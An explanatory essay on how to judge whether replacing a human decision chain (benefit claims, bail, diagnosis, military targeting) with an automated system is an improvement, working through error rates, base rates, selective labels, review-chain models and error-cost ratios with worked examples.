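# Replacing a human decision chain with an automated system: how to judge whether it is an improvement

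## Decision chains, error rates and the comparison at issue

A decision chain is the sequence of people who gather the facts of a case, judge it, review the judgement, approve it and hear any appeal. Benefit offices, hospitals, employers and armed forces all run such chains. Software can now do some of this work, so they have to decide whether to automate one link, several or all of them. The usual argument for automation is that the machine makes fewer mistakes than people do. That argument needs care because "fewer mistakes" can mean more than one thing, and because the people work as a chain rather than individually.

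### A benefit claim and a military target

The simplest decision chain for a benefit claim has three steps. A caseworker collects the documents and proposes a decision, a supervisor signs it or sends it back, and a claimant who loses can appeal to someone who had no part in the original decision.

Real decision chains are longer. For US disability benefits, a local field office checks the non-medical conditions, such as age and employment, and a state agency gathers the medical evidence, according to the Social Security Administration's *Disability Evaluation Under Social Security*. A disability examiner and a medical or psychological consultant there usually decide together. A claimant whom they refuse can ask a different team to reconsider, then appeal to an administrative law judge, the Appeals Council and finally a federal court. Quality reviewers also check a continuing sample of the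 state agencies' decisions, according to the Social Security Administration's *Determinations of Disability*.

Most of those later links come into play only after a refusal. Claimants don't appeal approvals, so a payment to someone who does not qualify will be found by the quality reviewers or some other check, if at all. An agency can also change the length of the chain without automating anything. The Social Security Administration (2025) told a conference of claimants' representatives that in January 2025 it began a two-year initiative that lets experienced examiners decide some adult claims for physical impairments without the consultant, provided the decision is fully favourable. Refusals still require the consultant.

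Military targeting follows a different sequence. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes US Army exercises in which soldiers practise it. They find possible targets, identify and locate them, filter out any that are not lawful and valid, prioritise the rest, assign each to a firing unit, and fire. The filter for lawful targets most resembles a benefit office's eligibility test. An error at that step cannot be appealed, so the checks before firing matter more than they would in an office that can correct a mistake by paying arrears.

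### Advising, taking over a step, taking over the chain

A machine can be used in a decision chain in very different ways. It may only advise, producing a score or recommendation for a person who makes the decision. It may replace a single step, such as collecting the documents, while people do the rest. Or it may replace the whole chain, receiving a claim and issuing a decision.

In their classic scheme for classifying automation, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) split the work into acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. Automation can apply to any of the four, to varying degrees. They also warned that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it, and can give the operator new things to coordinate. For example, a supervisor's job changes when they read a machine's recommendations instead of discussing cases with a caseworker,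 even if the formal structure of the organisation stays the same.

One piece of software can play several of these parts at once, as the US military's Maven Smart System does. Its computer-vision models label possible targets in satellite and drone images, and analysts validate the labels, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. Maven also ranks the aircraft or weapons that could carry out a strike, and a user picks one and gives the order. In these steps, the software advises. But *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) points out that systems of this type can also write and transmit the assignment messages that follow a decision. When they do, the software replaces a clerical step. The paper quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, promising that humans will always make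 the final decisions on what to shoot.

A person's final decision means little if that person lacks the time to make it. Defense One (2026) argued that an accidental American strike on a girls' school in Iran showed Maven moving the process along faster than people could validate the steps. The Pentagon's preliminary investigation found that the building had once belonged to a neighbouring military base and had been fenced off from it sometime between 2013 and 2016. This is weaker evidence about speed than it may look, because an out-of-date record can mislead a slow chain as well as a fast one, although a slow chain gives people more chances to look again.

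Under the UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, so a system that officially only advises may still be making the decision if a clerk clicks "accept" on every recommendation. The ICO, the UK data regulator, applies that test in its draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), to decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect on a person. The Act also requires anyone who automates such a decision to let the person contest it and obtain human intervention. A British benefits office could therefore automate every step up to the decision letter, but it would still need staff to handle challenges and requests for human intervention.

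California's rules for businesses cover technology that replaces or, in the California Privacy Protection Agency's words, "substantially replaces" human decision-making. *CPPA Approves Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology*, a summary by the law firm Faegre Drinker, says human involvement requires a reviewer who knows how to interpret the output, actually reviews it, and has authority to change the decision. This test is more practical than the British one, and an organisation could readily apply it to its own decision chain.

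Many organisations use a machine only to advise a human decision-maker, even where the machine does better alone. Most of them would say, as *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* does, that regulations and ethical principles require people to stay accountable for consequential choices.

*AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (2025) models an algorithm that only selects which information a person should use, without recommending a decision. The selection has to account for how well that person can use the information.

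Good advice does not guarantee a good decision. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models a person who shares much of the machine's information but treats its agreement as independent confirmation. In this model, if the overlap is large enough, assistance is never the best arrangement, and either the person or the machine should decide alone. A machine's error rate when it decides alone is therefore a poor guide to how well a caseworker will decide with its help. The figures below are for a machine that decides alone.

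### Accuracy and the two kinds of error

Accuracy is the share of all cases that a person or a system decides correctly. An incorrect decision is either a wrongful approval (a false positive), where the answer should have been no, or a wrongful refusal (a false negative), where it should have been yes. The base rate, or prevalence, is the share of incoming cases for which yes is the right answer.

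The base rate can make a useless system look accurate. If eight of ten claimants are eligible, a system that approves everyone without opening a file is 80% accurate. It wrongly refuses no one, but it pays both ineligible claimants.

Accuracy can be misleadingly high when the cases to catch are rare. *Tree Boosting Methods for Balanced and Imbalanced Classification* (2025) gives an example in which a classifier that flags nothing has an accuracy of 0.90. In two other examples in the paper, half of the cases the classifier flags are correct, and it finds half of the cases it should. Its accuracy is 0.67 in one and 0.90 in the other, only because the second has more easy negative cases. Accuracy can climb further with rarer events. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) notes that a model can reach 99% while detecting none of them. A milder version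 of the problem appears in real data. When *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) compared measures on records of credit-card default and bank marketing, accuracy stayed fairly high, but measures more sensitive to the rarer class showed that the models were weak on it.

Accuracy's second defect is that it gives both kinds of error the same weight. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) proves that ranking systems by accuracy is equivalent to ranking them by the harm they do, on the assumption that the two errors are equally harmful. In criminal sentencing, that would mean treating wrongful imprisonment and wrongful release as equally harmful. The paper concludes that accuracy is meaningful only when the harms of the two errors are balanced, the base rate is stable and people have agreed on the trade-offs.

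### The claims office

A hypothetical claims office receives 10,000 claims a year, of which 8,000 are eligible and 2,000 are not, so the base rate of eligibility is 80%. A caseworker deciding alone approves 90% of the eligible claims and 20% of the ineligible ones. A machine deciding alone approves 91% and 14%, respectively.

| Who decides | Wrongful refusals | Wrongful approvals | All errors | Accuracy |
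|---|---|---|---|---|
| One caseworker | 800 | 400 | 1,200 | 88% |
| The machine | 720 | 280 | 1,000 | 90% |
| Nobody (approve everyone) | 0 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 80% |

Accuracy here is a weighted average. If *b* is the base rate, *e* the share of eligible claims approved and *w* the share of ineligible claims approved, then

accuracy = *b* × *e* + (1 − *b*) × (1 − *w*).

When 80% of claimants are eligible, a caseworker who correctly decides 90% of eligible claims and 80% of ineligible ones has an overall accuracy of 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.80 = 0.88. A machine that correctly decides 91% and 86% has an overall accuracy of 0.8 × 0.91 + 0.2 × 0.86 = 0.90. If a change in the local economy raises the eligible share to 95% and both decide as before, the caseworker's accuracy rises to 89.5% and the machine's to about 90.8%. Approving everyone would then be 95% accurate, but few people would conclude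 that the office should stop reading the files.

The machine has a lower error rate than the caseworker on both eligible and ineligible claims. As long as those four rates hold, it makes fewer errors at any base rate and does less harm however one weighs a wrongful approval against a wrongful refusal. The objections to accuracy as a measure are sound, but they do not affect this result, because it depends on the error rates for each type of claim rather than on overall accuracy.

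The caseworker refuses 2,400 claims, 800 of them eligible, so a third of the people who receive a refusal letter should have had the money. The machine refuses 2,440 and is wrong about 720, or roughly 30%. The wrongful-refusal rates are only 10% and 9%, but they apply to so many eligible claimants that wrongful refusals make up a large part of all refusals.

The reduction of 80 wrongful refusals is also a net figure. The 720 people the machine wrongly refuses might be mostly the same people the caseworker would have refused, or they might all be people she would have approved. Different people would be wrongly refused in each case, although the totals would be the same.

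The machine makes fewer errors of both kinds than one caseworker, but the office needs to know more before it calls the machine an improvement.

The comparison should start with the caseworker's error rates. No real office has a list of who was truly eligible, so someone has to measure figures such as the 88%. The office should then decide whether one caseworker is the right comparison, since adding a second person changes both error rates and can change whether people or the machine perform better. Next, it should choose which steps to automate and decide how much better the machine must be to justify the switch. Cost and speed come after that, followed by whatever else the people in the chain were doing besides deciding claims. The office can then test the popular argument that a flawed machine is still better than flawed people. If the argument holds, the office can try the machine on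 real claims, monitor it during the trial and after the switch, and use all of this evidence to judge whether it is an improvement.

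## Measuring how well the existing chain decides

The measured performance of the existing chain is the baseline, and most organisations do not have one.

Offices that handle claims usually track how many they close, the average time each takes, the share they approve and the number of appeals. An office can have exact figures for all of these and still not know how often its decisions are wrong. Many offices also run quality checks, but checking that a file is complete and signed by the right person doesn't establish whether the decision was correct.

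People who make wrong decisions also often don't find out. Nobody appeals a wrongful approval, and a claimant who was wrongly refused may not appeal either, because he assumes the office knows the rules better than he does. An employer never sees how the engineer it turned down went on to perform. A radiologist who misses a tumour may not hear about it if the patient goes to another hospital. People in a decision chain therefore get feedback on a small and unrepresentative selection of their cases, and they can become very confident without becoming accurate.

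### Re-deciding, agreement and appeals

The most direct way to find the error rate is to draw a random sample of closed cases, remove every trace of the original decision, and have experienced people decide them again with plenty of time. Reviewers who can see the original decision tend to go along with it.

The sample has to be bigger than people expect. If the claims office re-decides 1,000 random claims, about 800 will be eligible and 200 ineligible. That is enough to estimate its wrongful-refusal rate (10%) to within about 2 percentage points and its wrongful-approval rate (20%) to within 5 or 6. The machine is only one percentage point better than the caseworker on eligible claims, so a sample of this size could easily miss the difference. Having the machine decide the same 1,000 claims helps, because then only the claims on which it and the caseworker differ affect the comparison.

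Reviewers make mistakes too. If a panel is wrong on a share *r* of claims, and its mistakes have nothing to do with the caseworker's, then a caseworker whose true error rate is *e* will appear to have an error rate of

*e* + *r* − 2*er*.

If the panel is wrong 5% of the time, the caseworker's 12% error rate will appear to be 15.8%, and the machine's 10% will appear to be 14%. That is tolerable, because both rise by a similar amount. A panel that learned the job in the same office and shares the caseworkers' habits is more worrying. It will mark some of their mistakes as correct and mark the machine wrong for avoiding them. A panel also sees only what is in the file, so it can't take into account a crucial document that the caseworker never asked for.

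Measuring agreement is easier than measuring accuracy, because nobody needs to know the right answer. The office gives the same case to two people separately and checks whether they reach the same decision. In *Noise* (2021), Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein describe an insurance company that did this with its underwriters. Executives expected two underwriters pricing the same case to differ by about 10%, but the median difference was 55%.

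When two caseworkers disagree on a yes-or-no decision, exactly one of them is wrong, so their average error rate must be at least half their disagreement rate. Two caseworkers with the error rates in the example, making their mistakes independently, would disagree on 20.8% of claims. The office could conclude that they are wrong at least 10.4% of the time. The true figure is 12%, because both are wrong on another 1.6% of claims, and comparing their decisions doesn't reveal those errors. High agreement proves much less, because if the whole office has misread a rule in the same way, its caseworkers will agree on the affected claims and get every one of them wrong.

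Reversals on appeal are good for finding which mistakes an office makes, but poor for estimating how many. Organisations probably quote the reversal rate so often because it takes no extra work to produce. Suppose 500 of the 2,400 people whom the caseworker refuses decide to appeal, and 300 win. The reversal rate is 60%, although only a third of the refusals were wrong. The office has found 300 of its 800 wrongful refusals and none of its 400 wrongful approvals. The rate also changes for reasons unrelated to the quality of decisions. A longer appeal form will discourage some claimants, and a tribunal that hears new evidence may reverse a decision that was reasonable on the original file.

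In some fields, later events show whether a decision was right. A borrower repays or defaults, and a defendant turns up in court or doesn't. No later event shows whether someone was eligible for a benefit, so a benefits office has to rely on re-deciding cases. Later outcomes have a serious gap as evidence, even though they seem to be the best kind where they exist.

### Selective labels

An organisation sees outcomes only for the cases it decided one way. For example, a bank learns whether a borrower repays only if it makes the loan. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, where a label is the recorded outcome for a case.

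Suppose a judge releases 700 of 1,000 defendants and jails the other 300. Of those released, 105 (15%) fail to return to court. An algorithm would also release 700 defendants, including 600 whom the judge released and 100 whom the judge jailed. It would jail the other 100 whom the judge released.

The court knows what happened to the 100 people whom the algorithm would have jailed. Say 40 of them failed to appear. That leaves 65 failures among the 600 whom both would release. But the court doesn't know whether the 100 whom only the algorithm would release would have appeared, because they were in jail and could not miss a court date. If *x* of them would have failed to appear, the algorithm's failure rate is (65 + *x*)/700, which could be anywhere from 9.3% to 23.6%. The algorithm's rate is lower than the judge's only if *x* is below 40.

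Released defendants with similar records may be a poor guide to *x*, because the judge saw more than the record. She may have jailed some people because of something they said in the courtroom, in which case they were riskier than the people with similar records whom she released. If those released defendants failed to appear 15% of the time, setting *x* to 15 would give the algorithm a failure rate of 11.4%, comfortably better than the judge's, but would not account for this extra risk.

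The best-known attempt to get around this is *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018), a study of more than 750,000 bail decisions in New York City from 2008 to 2013. Judges released a little under three-quarters of the defendants, and about 15% of those released failed to appear. State law required judges to consider only the risk of failure to appear, so the researchers trained an algorithm to predict it. They used the outcomes of released defendants, along with the charge, criminal record and age, but not race.

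They then simulated a court that jailed people in order of predicted risk. At the judges' own jailing rate, the simulated court had 24.7% fewer failures to appear. Alternatively, it could jail 41.9% fewer people with no increase in failures to appear. Both numbers are upper ends of the simulation's results, and no real defendant's bail changed.

These figures use similar defendants who were released to estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved. Kleinberg and colleagues also made a comparison that doesn't require this substitution. Some judges are much more lenient than others, and defendants are assigned to them nearly at random. In a simulation, the researchers started with the people lenient judges had released and had the algorithm jail the riskiest until its jailing rate matched a stricter judge's. Everyone the algorithm left free had actually been released, so the court knew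 how they behaved. The algorithm did better than the stricter judges here as well. This method can test jailing more people than a lenient judge does, but not releasing people whom even the lenient judges would jail.

They also repeated the main simulation assuming that jailed defendants were riskier than their records implied. The gains shrank but did not disappear. Together, these results are good evidence that judges were misranking defendants by risk, but weaker evidence for the exact size of the improvement.

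More recent work has focused on what an evaluator can conclude when outcomes are missing. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, warn that accuracy computed only from observed outcomes may be overstated where it matters most, for instance if the people denied bail would not have reoffended. They separate two situations. In one, outcomes are "missing at random", meaning that among defendants with the same recorded information, those jailed and those released pose the same risk on average. If every type of defendant also has some chance of release, the evaluator can correct for the missing outcomes by weighting. A released defendant of a type that judges usually jail counts for many people, because he represents the similar defendants who stayed in jail.

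In the other situation, the evaluator assumes nothing about why judges chose as they did. Liu and colleagues show that the evaluator can still draw some conclusions, though not get exact answers. They count an algorithm as fairer when it gives favourable decisions to two groups at more similar rates. With that measure, the observed data are sometimes enough to prove that an existing algorithm can be improved on, whatever the missing outcomes were. In those cases, they can construct a single replacement that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair.

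Rambachan and colleagues (2025), whose work Liu and colleagues discuss, compute upper and lower bounds on an algorithm's performance under different assumptions about how the decision-makers selected people. I expect bounds to be more useful than a single corrected figure to someone judging a proposal.

In the example above, the 100 unseen defendants would have to fail to appear more than 40% of the time, nearly three times the rate of the people the judge released, for the judge to come out ahead. Court staff can say whether that is plausible. A lender can also approve a small random share of the applicants it would normally refuse and see who repays, but few courts would release defendants at random to get better data.

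### What the machine is accurate at

An accuracy figure compares a machine's answers with an answer key, and the key may not record what the organisation cares about. The standard example is an algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined its scores for about 50,000 patients at a large academic hospital. The algorithm was meant to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but it predicted how much each patient would cost in the coming year, on the theory that sick people cost more.

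The algorithm predicted cost well for both Black and white patients. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, partly because they had less access to care. Black patients therefore had to be sicker to get the same score. At the score that triggered automatic enrolment, they had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than white patients. No test of how accurately the algorithm predicted cost would have revealed this disparity. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing it would raise the Black share of the patients selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

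The claims office could make the same mistake with its own archive. Past decisions are the easiest answer key to obtain, so a supplier might use them both to train the machine and to score it. A machine that copied the caseworker perfectly would score 100% on that test and still make 1,200 errors a year, while one that corrected some of her errors would score lower.

Medicine has better answer keys, but they vary. *Comparing Diagnostic Accuracy of Clinical Professionals and Large Language Models*, a meta-analysis, found that some studies used the final diagnosis from the patient's record, some used an answer set in advance by the case's developer, and others asked experienced specialists. These keys can also be wrong. Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* reports that Microsoft tested a diagnostic system on a set of emergency cases, and that clinicians who reviewed 71 cases from that collection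 corrected the reference diagnosis in 13 of them. If those 71 were typical, nearly one in five of the collection's reference diagnoses was wrong.

Even a perfect answer key covers only part of the job. An outside commentator in Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) pointed out that reaching a tricky final diagnosis does not reflect real clinical medicine, where outcomes are subtler and more varied. An emergency doctor also has to decide who can safely wait and who needs treatment before anyone knows what is wrong. Only a randomised trial could show whether patients fare better.

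### Which people, and under what conditions

The human side of a comparison is as easy to mismeasure as the machine side, and gets less scrutiny. A US Air Force experiment, the third in a series called DASH, shows several of the difficulties. People and software drew up plans for military problems, such as organising an air raid or protecting a damaged warship. People typically took around 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans were viable and tactically valid, according to the Air Force Test Center's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. The software took less than a minute, and 97% of the best system's plans were valid. In the Air Force's account, 90% is the reduction in time, though some press reports give it as the machine's score.

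The colonel in charge of the experiment gave Breaking Defense (2026) many caveats about the comparison, and the Lithuanian news site Diena.lt lists several. The organisers deliberately put the participants under stress and tight deadlines. Some were working outside their specialty, and the youngest had two years' training and no experience with electronic warfare. The participants and the software all used a new 20-page brief full of technical tables, which software can absorb quickly much more easily than people can.

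Some of these objections are stronger than others. Testing staff under stress is fair if the real job is stressful, and a war would bring plenty of unfamiliar technical detail. Testing them outside their specialty is fair only if a real headquarters would give them that work. If it would not, the 48% baseline is too low, and measuring by how much would require rerunning the test with the people who would do the work.

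The 97% is also hard to compare with the 48%, because it is the best system's score and the 48% describes typical human performance. Diena.lt reports that there were six systems. The top score among six is partly skill and partly luck, so a buyer should expect the winner to do somewhat worse next time. In the previous round, the software was only about as accurate as the human staff, according to Air University's *Air Force experiments with AI boosts battle management speed accuracy*. A general told Breaking Defense (2025) that not all of the machine's plans from that round would have worked. The tasks changed between rounds, so better software may not explain all of the difference.

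In the emergency-diagnosis study that Michigan Public covered, researchers gave a language model the records of 76 real patients at a Boston hospital's emergency department. At triage, when the least information was available, the model found the correct diagnosis in 67.1% of cases, compared with 55.3% and 50% for two doctors, according to ČT24, the Czech public broadcaster's news channel. The researchers did not clean up the records first, which makes this a more realistic test than most.

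Those scores represent 51, 42 and 38 of the 76 patients. The model beat the better doctor by nine patients, and each score has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. Two doctors are also too few to represent a hospital's staff. The model worked from text alone, with no scans or physical examination. That makes its score more impressive as a feat of reading, but a doctor on duty can look at the patient. Rodman, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public that the model would probably have done worse on the records of someone who had spent a month in hospital.

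Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, offers a rare chance to see what happens when researchers change one condition for the humans. It has a language model play a panel of doctors who ask questions, order tests and settle on a diagnosis. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, tested it on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Its most accurate configuration solved 85.5% of them. Twenty-one generalist doctors, working through a text chat on 56 of the cases, averaged 19.9%, and the best reached 41%.

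Nori and colleagues sensibly barred the doctors from using search engines and other online medical sources, because the published cases and their answers are online, but doctors do look things up in practice. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, objected that the test also took away colleagues and feedback, and that 21 doctors were too few to support broad conclusions. The difference in the number of cases is less of a worry, because the AI systems tended to do better on the 56 cases than on the full set.

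A later version of the study, published in *Science* in October 2026, addressed the objection about references. Doctors scored 22% without them and 36% with them, while the machine scored 83%, according to International Business Times' *A New Microsoft AI Diagnosed 83% Of Complex Medical Cases* (2026). Access to references therefore cut the machine's lead from 61 points to 47. Libnanews reports that on the emergency cases, which were a different and less unusual mix, the machine scored 80% and the doctors 47%, a lead of 33 points. The machine's score changed little across these comparisons, so most of the change in its lead came from the doctors' scores.

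A lead of 33 points is still very large, but the results don't show how the machine compares with the specialists and medical teams who usually handle such cases. The study included neither, as UA.News' *Microsoft AI diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* points out. Nori and colleagues themselves ask whether the machine should be compared with an individual doctor or a whole hospital team. They also note that none of their 304 patients was healthy, so they could not measure how often the machine finds a disease that isn't there.

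Small human samples can make a comparison almost meaningless. *AgentClinic*, which tests language models in simulated consultations, used three physicians as its human baseline. They averaged 54%, plus or minus 28.5 points, while the best model, now several generations old, scored 62.1%. With a spread that wide, three other physicians could have reversed the result.

### The general record of formulas against experts

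Any single comparison is unreliable, but psychologists have been collecting them for decades. *Clinical versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 studies in which experts and a fixed formula or statistical rule predicted the same things about human health or behaviour. On average, the mechanical methods were about 10% more accurate. The advantage held across types of task and did not depend on how experienced the experts were.

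The results behind that average vary widely. The formula did clearly better in 63 of the studies, the expert did clearly better in 8, and the two were about equal in the other 65. An organisation that picks a task at random should therefore expect a formula to do at least as well as its experts, but the gain may be nothing or much more than 10%. The experts did relatively worse when they had information from an interview, which counts against defending a human chain on the ground that people learn something from meeting the applicant.

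In hiring and university admissions, the advantage of formulas over expert judgement looks bigger. Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues (2013) compared these two ways of combining the same kinds of information about candidates, such as test scores and interview ratings. The formulas' results correlated with later job performance at 0.44, compared with 0.28 for the experts' judgements, even though the experts often knew the job and the organisation well.

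This record makes it reasonable to expect a competent machine to match or beat an individual expert at weighing a given set of facts, but it provides much less evidence about gathering them. Most of it also concerns individuals, while few organisations leave an important decision to one person. An office still needs to measure its own chain, because its cases may resemble those in the 8 studies in which the experts did better.

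### A checklist for a fair baseline

- Use the same cases. The people and the machine should decide the same random sample of the organisation's ordinary work, easy cases included, with enough of each type to count wrongful approvals and wrongful refusals separately.
- Give both sides the same information, and then run a second comparison in which each has whatever it would have in real use. The first tests judgement. The second is closer to what the organisation would get, since a caseworker can telephone a claimant and a machine may have access to databases that she does not.
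- Keep normal working conditions, with the usual time per case, caseload, reference works and access to colleagues.
- Test the usual deciders, and enough of them to show how much they vary. Record the average and the best, because which of them the machine ought to match is a legal and moral question. If several people normally handle a case in turn, test them in turn.
- Have people who cannot see either side's decisions set the answer key, and estimate how often the key itself is wrong.
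- Count the cases whose outcomes are missing, and work out how bad they would have to be to reverse the result.
- If several machines compete, choose the winner on one set of cases and measure it on another.

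## Comparing the machine's errors with those of the whole chain

The claims office's machine makes fewer errors of both kinds than one caseworker, but most offices have a second person review some of the decisions. Her review can raise or lower the number of eligible claims the office refuses and the number of ineligible claims it pays, depending on which decisions she sees.

### Two signatures or a second look at refusals

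The standard model comes from the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz in *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (1985). They wrote about investment projects, but the model fits any yes-or-no decision. It assumes that every case is either good or bad. A person approves a good case with probability *p*₁ and a bad one with probability *p*₂, and is skilled enough that *p*₁ is larger than *p*₂. People tell each other only "yes" or "no", and their mistakes are independent.

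In a two-signature chain, the second person sees only the cases the first has approved. If each person approves a share *p*₁ of the good cases they see and *p*₂ of the bad ones, the chain approves *p*₁² of the good cases and *p*₂² of the bad ones. Since both shares are below 1, their squares are smaller, so the second signature blocks some bad cases and also some good ones.

In a review-of-refusals chain, the first person's approval is final. The refusals, a share 1 − *p*, go to a second person, who approves a share *p* of them. Altogether the chain approves

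*p* + (1 − *p*)*p* = *p*(2 − *p*),

which is larger than *p*. It rescues good cases that the first person refused, and lets through more bad ones.

A second person therefore makes one kind of error rarer and the other more common. One person's approval rate, *p*, is exactly halfway between *p*² and *p*(2 − *p*), so the harm done by one person working alone is the average of the harm the two chains would do. Whatever the office's priorities, at least one of the chains is at least as good as one person, ignoring the cost of the second salary.

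Sah and Stiglitz suggest choosing between the chains by imagining that both people read every case. The chains reach different decisions only when the two readers disagree, in which case the review-of-refusals chain approves and the two-signature chain refuses. The choice therefore depends on whether the cases they disagree about are, on average, worth approving.

Two readers split on a share 2*p*(1 − *p*) of cases. If *b* is the base rate of good cases, *R* the harm of a wrongful refusal and *A* the harm of a wrongful approval, the review-of-refusals chain is better when

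*b* × *R* × *p*₁(1 − *p*₁) > (1 − *b*) × *A* × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂).

The left side represents the good cases among the split decisions and the right side the bad ones, each weighted by the harm of getting it wrong. (The factor of 2 cancels.)

*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1984) also covers a simple special case. If half the cases are good and both errors are equally harmful, the review-of-refusals chain is better than requiring two signatures whenever *p*₁ + *p*₂ is below 1. A second reviewer should therefore check the refusals of strict reviewers and the approvals of lenient ones. The claims office's caseworkers are lenient by this measure (0.90 + 0.20 = 1.10), so the office would want two signatures if half its claims were eligible. But it has four eligible claims for every ineligible one, and with that mix, review of refusals is better when the two errors are equally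 harmful.

### The claims office with two caseworkers

A chain that requires two signatures approves 0.90² = 81% of eligible claims and 0.20² = 4% of ineligible ones. A chain that gives refusals a second look approves 0.90 × 1.10 = 99% of eligible claims and 0.20 × 1.80 = 36% of ineligible ones. For 8,000 eligible and 2,000 ineligible claims, those rates give the following errors.

| Who decides | Wrongful refusals | Wrongful approvals | All errors | Accuracy |
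|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-signature chain | 1,520 | 80 | 1,600 | 84% |
| One caseworker | 800 | 400 | 1,200 | 88% |
| The machine | 720 | 280 | 1,000 | 90% |
| Review-of-refusals chain | 80 | 720 | 800 | 92% |

The same staff can be 84% or 92% accurate, depending on which decisions get a second reader. A supplier could truthfully tell an office that requires two signatures that a 90% accurate machine would raise its accuracy by six points, from 84%. The same machine would lower accuracy by two points in an office that reviews its refusals, because that office is already 92% accurate.

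Those totals count a wrongful approval and a wrongful refusal as equally harmful. To drop that assumption, let *c* be the error-cost ratio, the harm of one wrongful approval divided by the harm of one wrongful refusal. Measured in units of one wrongful refusal, the yearly harm is

- 80 + 720*c* for the review-of-refusals chain,
- 720 + 280*c* for the machine,
- 1,520 + 80*c* for the two-signature chain.

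The review-of-refusals chain does less harm than the machine when 80 + 720*c* < 720 + 280*c*, or 440*c* < 640, so *c* must be below about 1.45. The machine does less harm than the two-signature chain when 720 + 280*c* < 1,520 + 80*c*, or 200*c* < 800, so *c* must be below 4. The machine does the least harm of the three when *c* is between about 1.45 and 4.

Without the machine, the office would switch from one human chain to the other at a ratio of 2.25, where the two sides of Sah and Stiglitz's condition are equal. (Two caseworkers would split on 1,440 eligible claims and 640 ineligible ones, and 1,440/640 is 2.25.) At that ratio, each human chain causes 1,700 units of harm and the machine causes 1,350. The machine therefore helps most when the office has little reason to prefer one human chain to the other. An office that cares much more about one kind of error can already reduce it by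 choosing the human chain that makes fewer errors of that kind.

The thresholds also move with the mix of claims. Each one equals

*b*/(1 − *b*) × (difference in wrongful-refusal rates)/(difference in wrongful-approval rates).

The machine's lead over a chain depends on the mix of claims, unlike its lead over a single caseworker. If 95% of claimants were eligible, the machine would be best at ratios between about 6.9 and 19. If half were, it would be best between about 0.36 and 1. With the same staff and machine, an office with a ratio of 2 would choose the machine at today's 80%, the review of refusals at 95% and two signatures at 50%.

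### Which decisions have which ratio

An error-cost ratio is a judgement about harm, and people will disagree about it. Still, some decisions clearly belong near one end.

The ratio is low when an applicant urgently needs what he is asking for. Someone who wrongly loses a subsistence benefit may also lose his home, while a wrongful payment costs the public money, part of which it can recover. Many people would put that ratio below 1. In line with this view, the US disability agency decided to let examiners approve some claims alone, while refusals still need a medical consultant.

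Several US states have similar rules for health insurers. A 2026 law from the Colorado General Assembly lets insurers use AI to speed up approvals, but requires a clinician or other qualified professional to review and approve any refusal based on medical necessity. Nebraska bars insurers from refusing care based solely on AI output, and Texas bars AI from making adverse decisions, according to KLRD's *Briefing Book 2026* (2026), a guide from the Kansas legislature's research staff. None of these laws sets a ratio for weighing wrongful refusals against wrongful approvals. But if a refusal needs two reviewers and an approval only one, legislators were presumably more worried about wrongful refusals.

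Insurers seem to use AI in roughly this way. The National Health Law Program's *Federal AI Policy Threatens Prior Authorization Reform* reports a survey in which about three-quarters of plans use AI to approve requests for treatment and about 8–12% use it to support refusals.

Philadelphia's probation department had to put a number on how much worse one kind of error was than the other. It worked with criminologists on a tool that predicts who will commit a serious crime within two years, so that officers can supervise those people more closely. If "yes" means lighter supervision, a wrongful approval leaves a dangerous person without close supervision, and a wrongful refusal puts a low-risk person under too much of it. The department decided that a wrongful approval was 2.6 times as bad, according to the National Institute of Justice's *Predicting Recidivism Risk* (2013). It reasoned that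 a killing is worse than unnecessary supervision, as the Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Policy Digest* explains.

The ratio of 2.6, which seems low for an error that can end in murder, probably reflects the department's limited staff as well as how bad officials thought each error was. A higher ratio would have put more people under close supervision, and officials had already decided, after weeks of examining caseloads and staffing, that about 15% of probationers should count as high risk.

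Barnes, one of the criminologists, insisted that the agency's leaders, rather than its statisticians, should set the balance between the two errors, because the leaders have to live with the consequences. This is right, and for the same reason the supplier shouldn't set it either. Every machine comes with some balance built in, so if nobody at the office chooses one, the office gets the supplier's.

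At a ratio of 2.6, the errors of the claims office's machine would cause 1,448 units of harm, compared with 1,728 for two signatures and 1,952 for the review of refusals. Philadelphia's tool had different error rates and a different mix of cases, so its thresholds would also differ, and this result doesn't show that it was an improvement.

Ratios above 4 suit decisions in which a wrong "yes" is irreversible and a wrong "no" mostly causes delay. An army that strikes a school cannot undo the strike, but it can often look again at a target it rejected. Hospitals have two nurses check certain dangerous drugs for a similar reason. If "yes" means a conviction, Blackstone's maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer implies a ratio of about 10.

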